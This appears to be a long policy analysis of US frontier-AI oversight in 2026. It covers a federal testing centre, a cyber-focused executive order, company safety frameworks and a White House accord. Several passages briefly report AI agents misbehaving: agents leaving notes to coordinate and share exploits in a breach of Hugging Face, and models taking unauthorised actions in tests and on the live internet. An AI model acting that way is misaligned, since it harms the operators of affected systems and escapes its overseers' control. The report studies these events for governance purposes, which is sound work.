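Gujarat had hundreds of plants, so an auditor who lost one client could find another, and random assignment could make a difference. With only a handful of frontier developers, an auditor will repeatedly deal with the same companies and may hope to sell them other services later. The threat of customers leaving is also weaker. A clothing brand could move its orders to a different factory, but a government or bank that has built its systems around one of a few leading models cannot switch so easily.

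In a small industry, companies can watch one another, and the NRC counted only 27 members of INPO. Like nuclear operators, AI developers have reason to fear that one company's accident will bring restrictions on all of them. But INPO's peer reviews let a competitor's staff look closely at how a plant works, while AI developers treat their training methods as trade secrets. The law also doesn't require AI developers to insure one another, as it does nuclear operators.

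The speed of change is a bigger obstacle. An approved aircraft design normally stays approved indefinitely, and INPO re-inspects plants every two years. A frontier developer may release several models in two years and alter each of them after release. The MAX shows how much can go wrong when the overseer doesn't hear about even one change. For AI, changes to a model, rather than a fixed schedule, should probably trigger new inspections, much as the 2020 aviation law requires manufacturers to report new safety information as it appears.

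The hardest feature to copy is the back-check. It worked because two teams could measure the same pollutant at the same place and compare the result with a legal limit. Tests for dangerous abilities in AI are less settled. A model's score depends on how testers phrase the task, which tools they provide and how long they keep trying, so two honest teams can get different results. Experts also disagree about what level of ability is too dangerous. An agency could still have a second team repeat a sample of an auditor's tests under identical conditions, which would catch invented results but would not show whether the auditor had chosen the right tests.

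A duty to disclose depends less on agreement about how to measure risk. The FAA would not have needed an agreed risk scale to understand why a test pilot's reaction time of more than ten seconds mattered.

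## The US federal testing centre

CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, tests only the models that companies choose to hand over. The FAA still had the legal right to re-examine any work it had delegated to Boeing, but CAISI has no comparable right over any developer. Since June 2026 it has also had to fit into a second review scheme, whose rules are not public.

### Three names in three years

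The Biden administration announced the centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that specialises in measurement and does not regulate industry. The institute signed its first agreements with developers in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests or cover the other frontier developers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

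In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) sets out the centre's new mandate, which is to evaluate American and foreign models, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The centre would also look for hidden backdoors in rival countries' AI systems, help industry write voluntary standards, and serve as companies' main point of contact in the government. Abroad, it would defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". An agency can both test companies and defend them abroad, but defending them gives it a reason to avoid embarrassing them.

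The centre took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in autumn 2026, when the federal government replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a term President Trump prefers. Terrill (2026) writes in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. The centre's mandate on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* opens almost exactly as before, with "SI" in place of "AI".

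### What the centre tests

By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The document also announces new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had already renegotiated their agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities.

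For these tests, developers often supply a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. A released model usually refuses to help plan an attack, so a tester who used it would mostly learn how often it refuses. Testing the modified version shows what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

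The centre divides some of its testing work with Scale AI, a private company that builds evaluations for governments and businesses. In October 2026, Scale released a chemistry benchmark called DualChem under their partnership. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and synthesising compounds, where the same knowledge could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. The best reached roughly 67 percent. Models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use and answered it anyway. Scale found that they did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, although it had expected them to.

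These scores do not show that a beginner could make a weapon with a model's help, since making one also takes materials and laboratory skill. The test is useful to the government because developers have not seen it. Models trained on published questions can score well without having the ability the questions were meant to measure. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale supplied much of the capacity to write the questions. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the company could do the same in any field the government wanted, but that officials must analyse the results and make the decisions. In Abbott and Levi-Faur's terms, Scale is an intermediary, and it has a commercial interest in selling more tests.

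The centre cannot require developers to take its tests. A developer can refuse to sign an agreement, and the centre has no power to stop a release if a test goes badly. NIST credits the agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements" but gives no example. The Associated Press compares this with car safety. The federal highway safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. CAISI does the equivalent of the crash tests, but only on models whose developers agree to testing.

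### Ten million dollars and no permanent head

The Associated Press reported on the centre's condition in November 2026 (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about one eighth of what its British counterpart, UK AISI, receives.

That is a small sum compared with OpenAI's own use of AI. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI put its median researcher's use at $2,400 a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. CAISSI's whole budget would therefore cover AI use by about 17 such researchers (10,000,000 ÷ 600,000 ≈ 16.7), with nothing left for salaries. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI does not have to pay list prices for its own models and developers may let government testers use theirs free of charge. But if the centre needs free access, it depends on the companies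 it tests for tools as well as information.

The centre also lost two directors in 2026. The administration hired one in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, reports that nobody gave a reason. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. Other staff have left too.

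In June, administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports on the models it had reviewed. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported this, citing unnamed sources, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. The pause was meant to last while agencies implemented a new executive order. Testing would continue, and the centre could still share results inside the government. A White House spokeswoman replied that Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" involving many agencies, but did not explain why the reports had to stop. Members of Congress began asking for an explanation in August. In November, the Associated Press found that the centre was still not publishing.

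The centre still publishes some guidance. NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help that a model gives a user beyond what that person already knows. The centre has also issued practices for handling incidents during training and testing. Outsiders can read the centre's advice on testing, but not the latest models' results. Without those results, independent laboratories cannot catch mistakes by repeating the tests, the way the second teams did with pollution readings in Gujarat.

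### Closer to the White House

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, the news site The Information had described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) repeats that report and adds that Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre. All of these accounts rely on unnamed sources.

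Critics fear that the centre's findings, which bear on cyberattacks and biological weapons, could be politicised, and that officials close to the president could alter or play down results the industry disliked. Others argue that a small office deep inside the Commerce Department has little influence, and that working near the president could bring it prominence and perhaps money. A White House official told The Information that the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

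The second view has some merit. The centre lost two directors between April and July, so the Commerce Department gave it little protection. But according to the *Journal*, Cairncross was one of the officials who told the centre to stop publishing, so the move puts senior staff under someone who has already restricted what they can say. A bigger budget and a return to public reports would be good evidence for the optimistic view, but neither had happened by the time of the Associated Press report.

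Political pressure and industry capture are separate dangers, and protecting a testing centre from one does not protect it from the other. It could reject every request from OpenAI and still suppress a finding because the White House wanted good news about American AI.

### Executive Order 14409

The order that led to the pause followed the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected organisations. Trump signed the order on 2 June, and the Federal Register published it as *Executive Order 14409* (2026).

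Under the order, several departments and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, develop a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, which models reach the threshold and so count as "covered frontier models".

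A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building would count. If so, it can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The partners get early access so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. For example, a company that supplies software to power stations could use the model to find and fix flaws before criminals had an equally capable tool. The public may have to wait longer than 30 days, because that limit covers only the period before the partners get access.

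The order mentions only cyber capabilities, so as worded it would not cover a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. CAISI tests for biological and chemical risks, but the order never names it, and lists NIST only as one of several bodies for the lead departments to consult. Some officials complained to the *Journal* that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing, although Reuters reports that the centre has a role in the resulting scheme.

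Taking part is voluntary. Under the order's terms, the relevant section does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models, and nobody gains a right they can enforce in court. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order provides no new money. It also warns of gaps if major developers stay out, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if 30 days are too few to find the risks.

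The secrecy of the tests creates problems. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and the criteria will not go through the usual process of a published draft and public comment. The firm adds that a foreign developer may hesitate to submit its model to an American intelligence agency. There is a good argument for keeping the test questions secret, since developers could train a model to pass them and attackers could learn from them. That argument is weaker for the definition of a covered model, and weaker still for the qualifications of a trusted partner.

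The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts able to catch an error. It suggests giving the assessment to federally funded research centres, which do not depend on the developers for money. It also recommends that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. There are none at present, although the status lets a partner use the most capable models before its competitors do.

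### A rulebook that only some companies have seen

Officials finished the detailed framework by the order's deadline of 1 August. Three days later they briefed the leading developers, which had not seen the details before, Semafor reported. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The public knows the framework's contents only through leaks.

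By those accounts, the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk, though it reportedly defines neither condition clearly. Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. A mixed group of officials then reviews it for up to 30 days in a high-security environment with detailed access logs. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

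Smaller and open-source developers complain that the largest firms are shaping federal policy in private. They expect customers to prefer closed models that look "government-approved", while makers of open models do not know whether they could submit one. Companies outside the briefing may also have to decide whether to join a scheme they have not read. Nolan notes that the exclusion could help some of them, because a firm trying to catch up with the leaders would face fewer hurdles. The exclusion also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most, but a voluntary review before release was unlikely to reach those anyway, and CAISI can download them once they are released.

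On the day of the briefing, the White House would not comment on whether it would release the framework, and Nolan reported two days later that it had no plans to. CBS News found the document still unpublished on 10 September. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell whether joining the framework prevents a developer from sharing a model with a foreign government. This matters in practice for UK AISI, which tests American models before release.

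Representative Lori Trahan, who has proposed a civilian regulator for frontier AI, argues that the work belongs in an agency that people can see and question. The framework does badly by that standard. The order gives developers no right to appeal the NSA's decision, and a hospital that wants to become a trusted partner cannot find out how to qualify.

### How voluntary is it?

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, after telling officials who the partners were. It received permission for a general release in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts these events and concludes that the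 framework is voluntary in name only.

The Center is a progressive think tank and a critic of the administration, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute has also described the scheme as de facto licensing. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the series of case-by-case interventions a "shadow AI policy". The timing suggests, but does not prove, that Anthropic's experience influenced OpenAI. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), OpenAI said that cooperating was the best way to reach wider access, but that it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default".

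Just Security, an online law journal, argues that a formal licence would need a statute, existing or new, and not just an executive order, and that courts would quickly block a permit system without one. The government used export controls to take a model off the market, even though it had no general power to license models. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warns that American developers can now lose a flagship product with little notice, under criteria the public has never seen, and asks Congress to legislate.

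This is a shadow of hierarchy, since a state that has already withdrawn one model can credibly threaten to withdraw another. But companies can pre-empt a law only if they have some idea of what it would require. If a developer cannot predict what officials will object to, its safest course is to stay on good terms with them. That may delay a dangerous release, but it gives the developer much less reason to invest in safety work that officials have not asked for. It also lets a president favour one company over another without explaining why.

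### Models that never leave the company

The order and the framework both start from a planned release, but companies keep some of their most capable models for internal use, for months or permanently. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), developers often run internal models with fewer safeguards, including versions that will comply with any request. They may also let a model read private code, start training runs or direct other AI systems, which customers' chatbots cannot do. Some of these models help to build the next generation, so decisions inside the company affect what the public later receives.

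Regulators can learn about the models a company sells from users, journalists, researchers and competitors, but none of these people can observe models that a company uses only internally. Nuclear regulators keep inspectors at power plants, and drug companies must give the Food and Drug Administration their trial plans before they sell a medicine, but nobody has similar access to an AI developer.

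A power to demand documents does not fully solve this, because the regulator has to know whom to ask. Suppose a law lets an agency demand records from companies that train models above a certain size. If a company trains such a model and tells no one, the agency has no reason to demand its records, which are the only proof that the law applies. Kwon and Casper find this circularity in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from 2025. The bill would let the Energy Department obtain code, training data and the model itself. But its ban on non-compliant deployment covers only models that leave the developer's custody, so a company could break the bill's other rules for years unless an employee reported it.

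California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act go further. Both require large developers to send officials a confidential quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. New York also makes developers register, so the state at least knows whom to ask. But the states don't receive the underlying test data and have no independent way to check the summaries. Neither law defines the "extensive" internal use that requires a developer to review its risk assessments. European rules call for detailed reports when a developer places a model on the market, but for a purely internal model, regulators mainly see a general description of the company's safety process.

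Companies also change internal models without the clear versions that a public release requires. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January and then adjusts it every day in February. By March the model's abilities may be quite different, but if the company judges each adjustment minor, it never has to report a change.

OpenAI's security researchers traced a breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to the testing of an unreleased model in early May 2026. Nolan reports that AI agents struggling with security tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, and later used it to share partial exploits and divide up the work. An agency that monitored only released products could not have seen those notes. After several such incidents, a director at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) said that voluntary company reports had "proven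 insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reports and more visibility into internal use.

CAISI has tested unreleased models, but developers decide which ones it sees. The new framework may not help much. The 30-day review period never starts for a model that a company doesn't plan to release, and a model submitted shortly before launch may already have been in use inside the company for months. One reported rule would limit employees' access to a model while officials review it, but this would restrict internal use for a month at most, and only for models planned for release.

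### Which parts of capacity are missing

The centre's most obvious shortage is money, which is also the easiest to correct. Matching the British budget would cost about $70 million more a year, which Congress could easily afford. More money would also help with expertise. The centre's 40 evaluations and its access to specialists across the government show that it already has some expertise, but it is losing staff and has no permanent leader.

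Even with a larger budget, the centre could not demand a model or delay a release unless Congress gave it the legal power to do so. It probably needs that power to get reliable information about internal models, because developers have little reason to volunteer bad news about systems that outsiders do not know exist. The centre's independence needs separate protection, such as a director whom the White House cannot easily dismiss and a duty to publish results, because otherwise more money and power would make the centre more useful to whoever controlled it.

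The export controls show how fast the government can act when it is willing. Its lack of information is closer to a real inability, because even an administration determined to inspect every dangerous model would first have to find out which ones exist.

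## Anthropic's rules for its own models

CAISSI can test only what developers hand over, so most decisions about a new model still follow rules that its developer wrote. Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and eleven other companies had similar ones by early 2026. Anthropic had issued nine versions by July 2026 and keeps the old ones public, so outsiders can see what it did when a rule became hard to meet.

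### How a safety framework works

In a safety framework, a developer promises to add safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of a dangerous ability, called a capability threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets four thresholds. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it. Anthropic then applies safeguards called ASL-3, which include classifiers (programs that scan requests and answers and block dangerous ones) and protection against theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy). The other thresholds cover help with designing new kinds of weapons, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of research.

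Testing is the hardest step. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not show that a novice could build a weapon. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution.

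Anthropic's staff write a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the company's scaling policy, decide whether the report is good enough and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to hold the company to its public mission. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors' models pose anyway.

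The policy requires an outside review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the research-automation threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge it. The trust can also request a review. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. This is better than the old system in Gujarat, where each plant hired whichever auditor it liked, but Anthropic still selects the reviewers. A separate yearly review by a third party checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but following procedures doesn't guarantee safety, since Boeing and the FAA had followed theirs when they approved the 737 MAX.

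Anthropic's definition of automated research therefore matters a great deal. Under the July version, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, so that one year brings two years' progress. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

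In July, Anthropic added that AI tools which only keep progress from slowing down would not meet the second test, even if progress would be dramatically slower without them. It reasoned that such a trend may continue, while the threshold is meant to detect the start of a rapid acceleration. This reasoning is defensible, but Anthropic has now changed the definition three times in 2026, and each change also affected when it must submit to outside review.

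OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework work similarly. OpenAI's 2025 version requires safeguards before release for models with "high" capability, and also during development for those with "critical" capability. OpenAI may relax a requirement if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and looks for early signs that a model is approaching one. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* cites a finding by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that developers share no common threshold for a dangerous ability. One company could therefore treat a model as dangerous while another considers a similar model acceptable.

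### Dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing a catastrophe without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this language, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund, published by the research group GovAI. Anthropic kept its existing protections, but some stronger ones that it had promised for later models became recommendations for the whole industry. These include security good enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model.

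Anthropic mainly argues that one company cannot control the total risk. If Anthropic paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

The company had other reasons too. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but the test results were too ambiguous to persuade anyone, and US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the strongest safeguards were also more than any single company could achieve. Anthropic quotes a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add that the old rules gave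 Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force an expensive pause.

The argument about competitors is convincing for a pause of a year or more, but much less so for a short one. Anthropic delayed a training run by six weeks in November 2026, apparently without expecting to lose its position. It could have promised in February to accept delays of a few months and made only longer ones depend on its rivals. Williams and Freund suggest other promises that would have been little burden, such as a minimum number of staff for safety goals, or board approval before the release of any model above a certain capability.

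The old promise was also weaker than many people believed. From the start, a footnote let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor. The second version widened this exception to cover any developer about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In effect, Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards it could relax if others were lax, whereas it now starts with looser ones and promises to tighten them if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead. It will rarely have such a lead, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

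On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, the new policy removed that threshold. In May 2025, the month it first put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect, Anthropic had also narrowed their security requirements to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

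Neither change proves bad faith. Anthropic gave a technical reason for the 2025 change, and in 2026 it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 although its policy did not require one. But a company that writes its own rules can change a requirement just before having to meet it, and outsiders have no reliable way to tell whether it did so to fix the requirement or to avoid it.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later came to view it more favourably. They reasoned that Anthropic was unlikely to pause in any case, so if the promise had stayed in the policy, the company would have either broken it or used the exception and played down the risk. They also valued the new risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic never releases. Others were harsher. The blogger Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought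 Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered such commitments worthless.

The change fits the prediction that companies that face no credible threat of legislation will keep their easy promises and drop the demanding ones. Anthropic's own explanation is similar. It could implement the ASL-3 safeguards alone but doubted that it could do the same at the next level, and it saw no sign that the government would require its competitors to adopt such safeguards too.

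### Mythos and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because its hacking ability had increased sharply. This was the company's most conspicuous act of restraint that year, and its managers chose it without being required to by the company's safety framework. Version 3.0 of the framework had no threshold for cyberattacks, and earlier versions had only promised to keep assessing the danger.

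Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to organisations it chose so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. UN Today reports that around 40 technology firms and some institutions took part, and that they received credits to pay for using the model.

The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that Mythos made a real jump in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. This supports Anthropic's caution, because attackers have to exploit a flaw to do damage. But defenders mostly need help finding flaws, so the findings are less encouraging about the programme's benefits.

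On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Three days later the government imposed its export controls, overruling Anthropic's judgment that the model was safe enough to sell.

There is a good case that only Anthropic could have acted in time. Mythos's hacking ability came with better general reasoning rather than from specific training, so outsiders had little reason to expect it. No agency had the power to stop a release because of a model's hacking ability, and Trump's order on voluntary review was nearly two months away. If Anthropic had released the model and waited for officials to react, criminals would have had it at the same time as the companies they attack.

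UN Today accepts that the danger may be real, but objects that a private company decided, without a government mandate or international oversight, who received the model. Water companies and hospitals outside the programme still had flaws in their software, and could not find out why Anthropic had passed them over or ask it to reconsider. The chosen firms gained a tool their competitors lacked. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the selection, because some recipients of free credits may later become paying customers.

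The argument about time justifies holding the model back, which any company may do with its own product, but it does not justify Anthropic choosing the recipients by itself for two months. Anthropic could have kept the model private and, within a week or two, asked the federal cybersecurity agency which power companies and hospitals most needed it. It could also have published its selection criteria. The June order is a step in this direction because trusted partners are chosen jointly, although outsiders cannot question those choices either.

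### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon the month it rewrote its policy. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses" and that Anthropic refused. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government would not accept any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets officials exclude a supplier from government contracts.

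In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

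The dispute is strong evidence that the American government can coerce a frontier developer when it wants to. But the government used its power to remove a restriction, whereas the theory of the shadow of hierarchy is about threats that make companies accept more restrictions. The majority's reasoning also gives developers an incentive to keep less control over their models. A developer is better able to prevent harm if it can update a model, watch for misuse and refuse certain requests, but the court treated some of that control as a reason for distrust.

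The Pentagon also has a serious argument. If a private company should not decide alone which hospitals receive Mythos, it is not obvious why it should decide which lawful operations an elected government may carry out. One answer is that refusing to sell a service for a particular purpose is a narrower power than allocating a scarce tool, because the Pentagon could buy from another developer. That answer is weaker if one company's model is far ahead or all the leading companies insist on the same terms.

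Anthropic could at least challenge the designation in court, where judges had to give reasons, and it won once. An organisation left out of Project Glasswing had no such way to challenge its exclusion.

### Two slowdowns that no threshold required

Anthropic slowed its own work twice in the second half of 2026. In July it disclosed incidents in which its models took unauthorised actions during security tests. The UK AISI reported another incident, in which Mythos 5 acted without permission on the live internet. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company stopped some higher-risk training of unreleased models for several weeks while it improved its monitoring. Anthropic had earlier argued that it would not need to pause if it followed its safety rules.

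OpenAI had already paused some of its training for two weeks after its models breached Hugging Face. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed both OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

The second slowdown came after the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement on 18 November calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Anthropic's shares began trading the next day. The statement accused the company of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and its organisers also cited the dropped promise to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Supporters ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, which suggests they did not all have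 the same complaint.

Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees from model development to safety and security, and would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

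*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), from forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model underestimates the effect slightly. The figure is small because the company's other research continues during the delay. The 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic kept it up while AI took over more of the research, postponing full automation of that research by about two weeks. These estimates do not measure how much safer the next model will be, which was Amodei's stated reason for the delay. Outsiders would need to see the security and alignment work to judge that.

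*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. A one-day rise in a newly listed stock is weak evidence, but it gives little support to the idea that investors will punish any delay for safety. If they did, that would be one reason for a company not to promise delays in advance.

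Amodei's broader defence of the company is that it can raise standards by competing at the frontier, a strategy he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. He concedes that a leading company also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this is a bad trade-off if Anthropic's own standards are too low, and that the company could set an example from second place.

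The main disagreement is whether Anthropic's example improves safety enough to outweigh the time lost to its competition. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, but Williams and Freund worried that the February rewrite would give other developers an excuse to weaken their promises. Nobody has measured the effects of Anthropic's example or its competition well enough to settle the question.

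If the government lacks only the will to regulate, commitments should loosen and tighten as the prospects for legislation change, and the year's events fit that pattern. Anthropic dropped its promise in February, when it saw little appetite in Washington for safety rules. It announced the November delay just after voters had turned against AI in the midterm elections, when House Democrats were promising to make regulation a priority. But the summer's incidents, the stock market listing and more capable models could also explain the change, and one year of evidence from one company is not enough to separate these causes.

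### Do voluntary commitments fail?

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* gives developers' voluntary commitments its lowest rating, "failing", on four of six dimensions, including legitimacy and accountability. The ratings are one analyst's judgments, and the paper states that it cannot determine whether the commitments fail because the models are so capable or because the commitments are voluntary. Anthropic's record points to the second explanation. The company could rewrite its thresholds because no law stopped it, and the same would have been true of a simpler technology.

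The paper's test of legitimacy is whether those in charge justify their decisions in terms that the people affected could reasonably accept. By that test, "failing" seems too harsh for Anthropic in 2026. It published long explanations for the February rewrite, and it must explain in its risk reports why it thinks a model's benefits justify its dangers. Much of the paper's evidence concerns a different problem: no public body authorised the developers to define the risks or choose the tests. That criticism is correct. Anthropic's rules lack input legitimacy, in the sense used earlier, and better explanations cannot provide it.

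The paper assesses accountability by whether outsiders can get information, demand a justification and impose consequences, and finds that they can do none of these. The finding about information is now partly out of date, because Anthropic has let outside evaluators, including METR, work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. The White House accord it signed in September also encourages this. But Anthropic granted the access voluntarily and can send the evaluators away.

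The other two findings are better supported. Critics can ask Anthropic to justify a decision, and it often replies, but its policy gives no outside body the power to require an answer. The trust comes closest to acting as a judge, and it is part of the company's own structure. The government imposed consequences on Anthropic in 2026 through the supply-chain designation and the export controls, but neither was a penalty for breaking a promise in its safety framework.

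## The White House accord of September 2026

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because it had written the promise itself. On September 29, 2026, leaders of Anthropic and five other technology companies met President Donald Trump at the White House and signed a new agreement to check their own safety controls and hire outsiders to check them too. The agreement, known as both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, creates no legal duties, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

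### Four layers of control

Dario Amodei signed the accord for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Trump also signed it and posted the text on his social media site. The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. It is public, unlike the review framework that officials had shown to the leading developers in August.

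Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should also stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
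- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
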